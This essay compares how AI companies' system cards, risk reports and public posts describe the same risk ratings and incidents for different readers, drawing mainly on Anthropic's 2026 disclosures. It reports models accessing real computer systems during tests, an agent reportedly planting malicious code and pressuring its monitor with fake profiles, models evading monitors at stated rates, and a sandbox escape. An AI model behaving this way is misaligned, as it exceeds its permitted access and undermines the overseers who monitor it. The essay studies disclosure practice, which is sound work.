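| 14 August | Risk Report | Specialists and officials | "low", up from "very low" |
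| 1 September | System card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, summary | General readers | "low rather than very low" |

The September card seems to contradict the June card, whose summary already gave the rating as "low" until Anthropic corrected it to match Section 2.4.4. The original wording was much more likely an editing mistake than a quiet change of mind. Anthropic wrote in the uncorrected summary that the rating "remains", and the previous rating, from its April update, was "very low". The error also made the model sound more dangerous, so Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from it. Anthropic's adoption of the "low" rating in August was a coincidence.

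In the launch announcement, Anthropic told customers that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was "low". On the same day, it rated the risk "very low" in the body of the card. The announcement described how much the model deceived people, helped with misuse or otherwise misbehaved in automated tests, whereas the card's rating covered the risk of significant harm. Both statements can be true, because a model can misbehave occasionally without causing significant harm, but a customer who saw them side by side could easily think they contradicted each other.

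New information from the cybersecurity tests caused a real change in August. But in the body of the September card, Anthropic said its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation", and it left this out of the summary.

The summary is more worrying than the body on another point. Anthropic wrote in the summary that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at completing hidden tasks without detection, which is weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. On one such test, LinuxArena, the model did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. In the body, Anthropic added that it had since switched to a stronger monitor. Mythos 5.1 evaded the new monitor 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Mythos Preview, with optimised prompts, had evaded the old one 15% of the time. In both cases, specialists got reassurance that readers of the summary did not,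 which is the reverse of Simula's complaint in June.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the August change to a wider audience. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty, which is not quite the same as greater risk. The headline is still fair, because a company that trusts its evidence less should usually expect somewhat more danger.

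Mowshowitz doubts that "very low" was justified. The August report separately gives a rating of "low" to the danger that somebody deliberately builds bad behaviour into a model, for instance by planting data for it to train on, and the overall risk can't be lower than one of its parts. Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium" for the overall risk, but also observed that none of these labels seems to have a strict definition. Without one, readers can see that the rating has changed but not by how much.

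### When Claude models got into other people's computers

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had accessed real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case from its own testing of Mythos 5.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Likely readers | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic's post | Press and public | "three real-world incidents" |
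| 30 July | *Wall Street Journal* headline | Public | "Hacked Three Companies During Tests" |
| 10 August | Letter from Representative Casar | Anthropic and the public | "hacking activity targeting real people and organizations" (the UK case) |
| 14 August | Risk Report | Specialists and officials | Incidents given as the reason for a higher misalignment rating |
| 31 August | Anthropic's post on alignment and security | Public and officials | "unauthorized access to real computer systems" |
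| 1 September | System card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, summary | General readers | "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations" |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states plainly that the company's models had gained access to real systems. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards for the test, and a mistake in the set-up of an outside test environment let them reach the internet. The phrase in the card published the next day is much vaguer. It could equally describe a model that cheated on a test, and it doesn't show that the models had entered other people's systems.

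The two documents may differ because they have different subjects. New information is an unlikely explanation, since they came out on consecutive days. The card is about Mythos 5.1, and the incidents had come to light a month before its release. In the same summary, Anthropic was frank about a milder incident that did involve Mythos 5.1, in which the model exploited a flaw in a test sandbox to read files outside it. This suggests the company was saving space on old news rather than avoiding the subject. But it cited the earlier incidents as its reason for a higher risk rating, so readers need to understand them to judge that reason.

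Specialists got more information in the September card, which has a section on models attempting cyberattacks outside the scope of their task. The June card's contents page lists no such section.

Officials described the UK case far more vividly than Anthropic did. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, an agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person monitoring it. Anthropic's 31 August post began by calling this "a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet", and added that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A legislator demanding answers has reason to emphasise the harm, and a developer the test conditions. Readers need to know both to work out how likely something similar is outside a test.

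Rep. Casar's office and Mowshowitz give the figure 141,006 different meanings. Casar's office describes it as the number of test runs that Anthropic reviewed, which would make it a measure of how thoroughly Anthropic looked for incidents. Mowshowitz treats it as the number of times a model had unintended access to the internet, which would make it a measure of how often Anthropic's containment failed.

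Earlier cards could hardly have covered the three incidents, whoever their readers were. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic noticed them only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old tests.

### Eleven months without bioweapon filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for filtering bioweapon content did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models, according to The Next Web, which cites the August Risk Report. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that might have revealed the problem. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations, and many of the firms that supplied them could not have screened out someone who wanted to make a known weapon.

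Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people typed during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Likely readers | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | System card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Section 1.5 | Mixed | Classifiers "deployed with all recent frontier models" |
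| 14 August | Risk Report | Specialists and officials | Flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms" |
| 1 September | System card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Section 2.1.2.1 | Mixed | Risk "low, but still not negligible", with a link to the Risk Report |

Anthropic published several system cards during the eleven months, including those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but it probably could not have warned readers in them. The setting had disabled the logs, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, says the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier.

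The June card is a harder case because the gap had ended about two months earlier. Anthropic's statement in Section 1.5 was about the models it had released, and may well have been accurate. But a reader would naturally assume that a filter deployed with every recent model also covered the company's contractors. Anthropic could have added an exception to that sentence if it closed the gap in April because somebody had discovered it, but not if it changed the setting for another reason and worked out the history later.

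Anthropic certainly knew about the gap by September, but the new card, published 18 days after the Risk Report, doesn't mention the contractors in its executive summary or its overview of chemical and biological risks. Anthropic wrote only that the remaining risk was not negligible "for reasons discussed in our most recent Risk Report", with a link to the 186-page document. In the card's section on alignment, by contrast, Anthropic told readers which sections of the Risk Report to consult. The overview also lists "access controls for guard exemptions" among Anthropic's protections. This is the kind of control that had failed, but only someone who already knew about the gap would see the connection.

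The intended reader could plausibly explain the difference. A customer deciding whether to use Fable 5.1 mainly needs to know that the filters work in the product, which the gap did not affect. But one of Anthropic's safeguards failed for eleven months before anyone fixed it, and an official deciding whether to trust those safeguards needs to know that. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to worry most about the implication that similar mistakes may exist elsewhere.

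The Risk Report also shows Anthropic revising an old rating because of new knowledge. Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low" in February, then in August restated that February rating as "low". The filters had already been off in February, so the situation being rated had not changed.

Journalists who read the same report emphasized different findings. Axios and most other coverage led with the misalignment rating and an unreleased model. A day later, The Next Web argued that the gap in the filters was more serious than either. The public may therefore not hear about a document's most important finding, even when the document has many readers.

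### A training error in words and in figures

Anthropic also gave different amounts of detail about the errors that let its training process score models' private reasoning. In the June card it mentioned only "a small fraction of episodes", but in the Risk Report it gave figures.

| Model | Share of training episodes affected |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
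| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Although 2.7% can reasonably be called a small fraction, it is ten times the share for Opus 4.8, which was released shortly before. Anthropic wrote in the June card only that the error had also happened "with some prior models". A researcher deciding how far to trust the model's visible reasoning needs the figure.

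When each document was published may matter as much as who it was written for. Anthropic acknowledged that it had repeatedly believed it had fixed nearly all such errors and then found more, so it may not have had a reliable estimate in June. The September card would have been a good place to add one for the earlier models, since many people will never read the Risk Report.

### OpenAI's two explanations for GPT-4

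One small example is OpenAI's explanation for its secrecy about GPT-4. The GPT-4 report gave both competition and safety as reasons, but in an interview the same week, Ilya Sutskever ranked competition first.

The two accounts are consistent, but the importance given to each reason changes how a reader sees the decision. A policymaker who read only the report might have thought that OpenAI was mainly protecting the public. However, Sutskever was one person answering a reporter's questions, whereas the report had to represent the whole company. The reporter's chance to ask follow-up questions may explain the difference as much as the audience does.

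### The case for separate reports

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should decide who a report is for before writing it. Their essay draws on decades of work on sustainability reports, in which companies describe their effects on the climate, human rights and communities. Wallace works at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings technology companies together with researchers and campaigners, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

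They start from the idea that people read reports to make decisions, and that different decisions need different information. Some readers care about one model, some about the whole system around it, and others about the company. They think a single report can't satisfy all of these readers.

They decide what goes into each report using materiality, a test from financial reporting. A fact is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it "could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions" of the report's main readers, so a fact can be material in one report but not in another. For example, they say benchmark scores may help researchers and customers but probably mean little to investors or policymakers.

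The table lists four groups of readers from the essay and the decisions they make. The last column applies the test to Anthropic's three incidents.

| Reader | Decision | What would be material about the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Where to put their money | Likely legal costs, lost customers and new restrictions |
| Governments | What rules to make and how to enforce them | Who was affected, who had warned the company, and when it told the victims |
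| Civil society groups | What protections to campaign for | Who suffered harm, and whether Anthropic helped them |
| AI researchers | How to make models safer | The instructions the models received and the reasoning they produced |

Casar's follow-up letter fits this scheme well. In it, Casar asks whether anyone had warned Anthropic beforehand and which of the company's internal systems a compromised model could reach. These questions matter much more to a legislator than to someone choosing a coding assistant. But Casar also asks for the models' instructions and reasoning, so officials sometimes need the same technical detail as researchers.

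Anthropic already writes one kind of document for named readers, the Threat Intelligence Reports that Allison-Hope and Wallace point to. These reports describe misuse that the company has disrupted and are meant to help governments, cybersecurity teams and other AI developers stop similar threats. The September 2026 edition describes a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Because Anthropic knows who these reports are for, it can start with what those readers might act on.

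### Investors as readers

Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 made investors a more formal audience. US securities law has its own materiality test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. This test covers a much wider range of facts than California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but it protects investors rather than people whom the company's models might harm.

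For an investor, a move from "very low" to "low" is hard to put a price on, especially when the terms aren't defined. The break-ins are easier to price because they could lead to lawsuits or new rules. Investors also saw in June how quickly a government's view of risk can cost a company sales, when the export order took Anthropic's two best models off the market. A document written for investors might therefore treat a dangerous capability mainly as a regulatory problem.

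Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that investors' interests are broader than that in practice, because a company's success depends on its relationships with customers, governments and society. They give the backlash against data centres as an example of public anger becoming a business risk. This brings investors' needs closer to the public's, but only for harms that eventually affect the company's business, and a near miss that nobody hears about may never do so.

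The Partnership on AI (PAI) published draft Disclosure Recommendations earlier in 2026 and has asked for comments. They are meant to help companies identify material information about AI's effects, risks and opportunities and include it in financial, sustainability and other public reports. PAI presents them as a way to give investors better information about how companies use AI, so they seem to apply to a bank that relies on Claude as well as to Anthropic. If banks had to explain AI risks to their shareholders, they would have more reason to press developers for details.

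### Would separate reports make it easier to hide things?

One objection to separate reports is that they let a company tell each reader less. The company chooses each document's main readers, which determines what counts as material. Anthropic could argue that the gap in its bioweapon filters was not material to customers, because the product was unaffected, or to investors, because the gap cost little to fix. If it then described the gap only in a confidential report to a regulator, the public would never find out, even though each omission might be defensible.

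A single public card offers some protection against this, because a fact included for one reader is available to all of them. But a finding can also be easy to miss in a long card. When Anthropic put the UK institute's sabotage result on page 130 of the June card, few readers noticed it. Bad news would be harder to hide in a ten-page report for policymakers, though a company could still leave it out.

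Anthropic's record partly supports both sides. It disclosed the filter gap in a separate report that did not have to coincide with a product launch, where it may have found it easier to be candid. The September card, written for a launch, contained only a general reference to that report. People who read both could work out what had happened, as journalists did within a day, but a customer who relied on the card alone would have missed it.

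Allison-Hope and Wallace want reports to be consistent and comparable, which would help with part of this problem. But they define consistency as using the same methods and categories from year to year, and comparability as letting readers track a company over time and against others. Neither definition covers two reports that one company publishes in the same month. Separate reports would be much safer if these principles also applied across documents.

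Each developer could keep a public list of its current risk ratings, serious incidents and safeguard failures, with dates and definitions. Every report could then explain the entries that matter to its readers and link to the whole list. Some entries would still need redactions, as Risk Reports do, but outsiders could check whether a serious finding in one document was missing from another. A customer reading the September card could have followed the link to a plain description of the gap.
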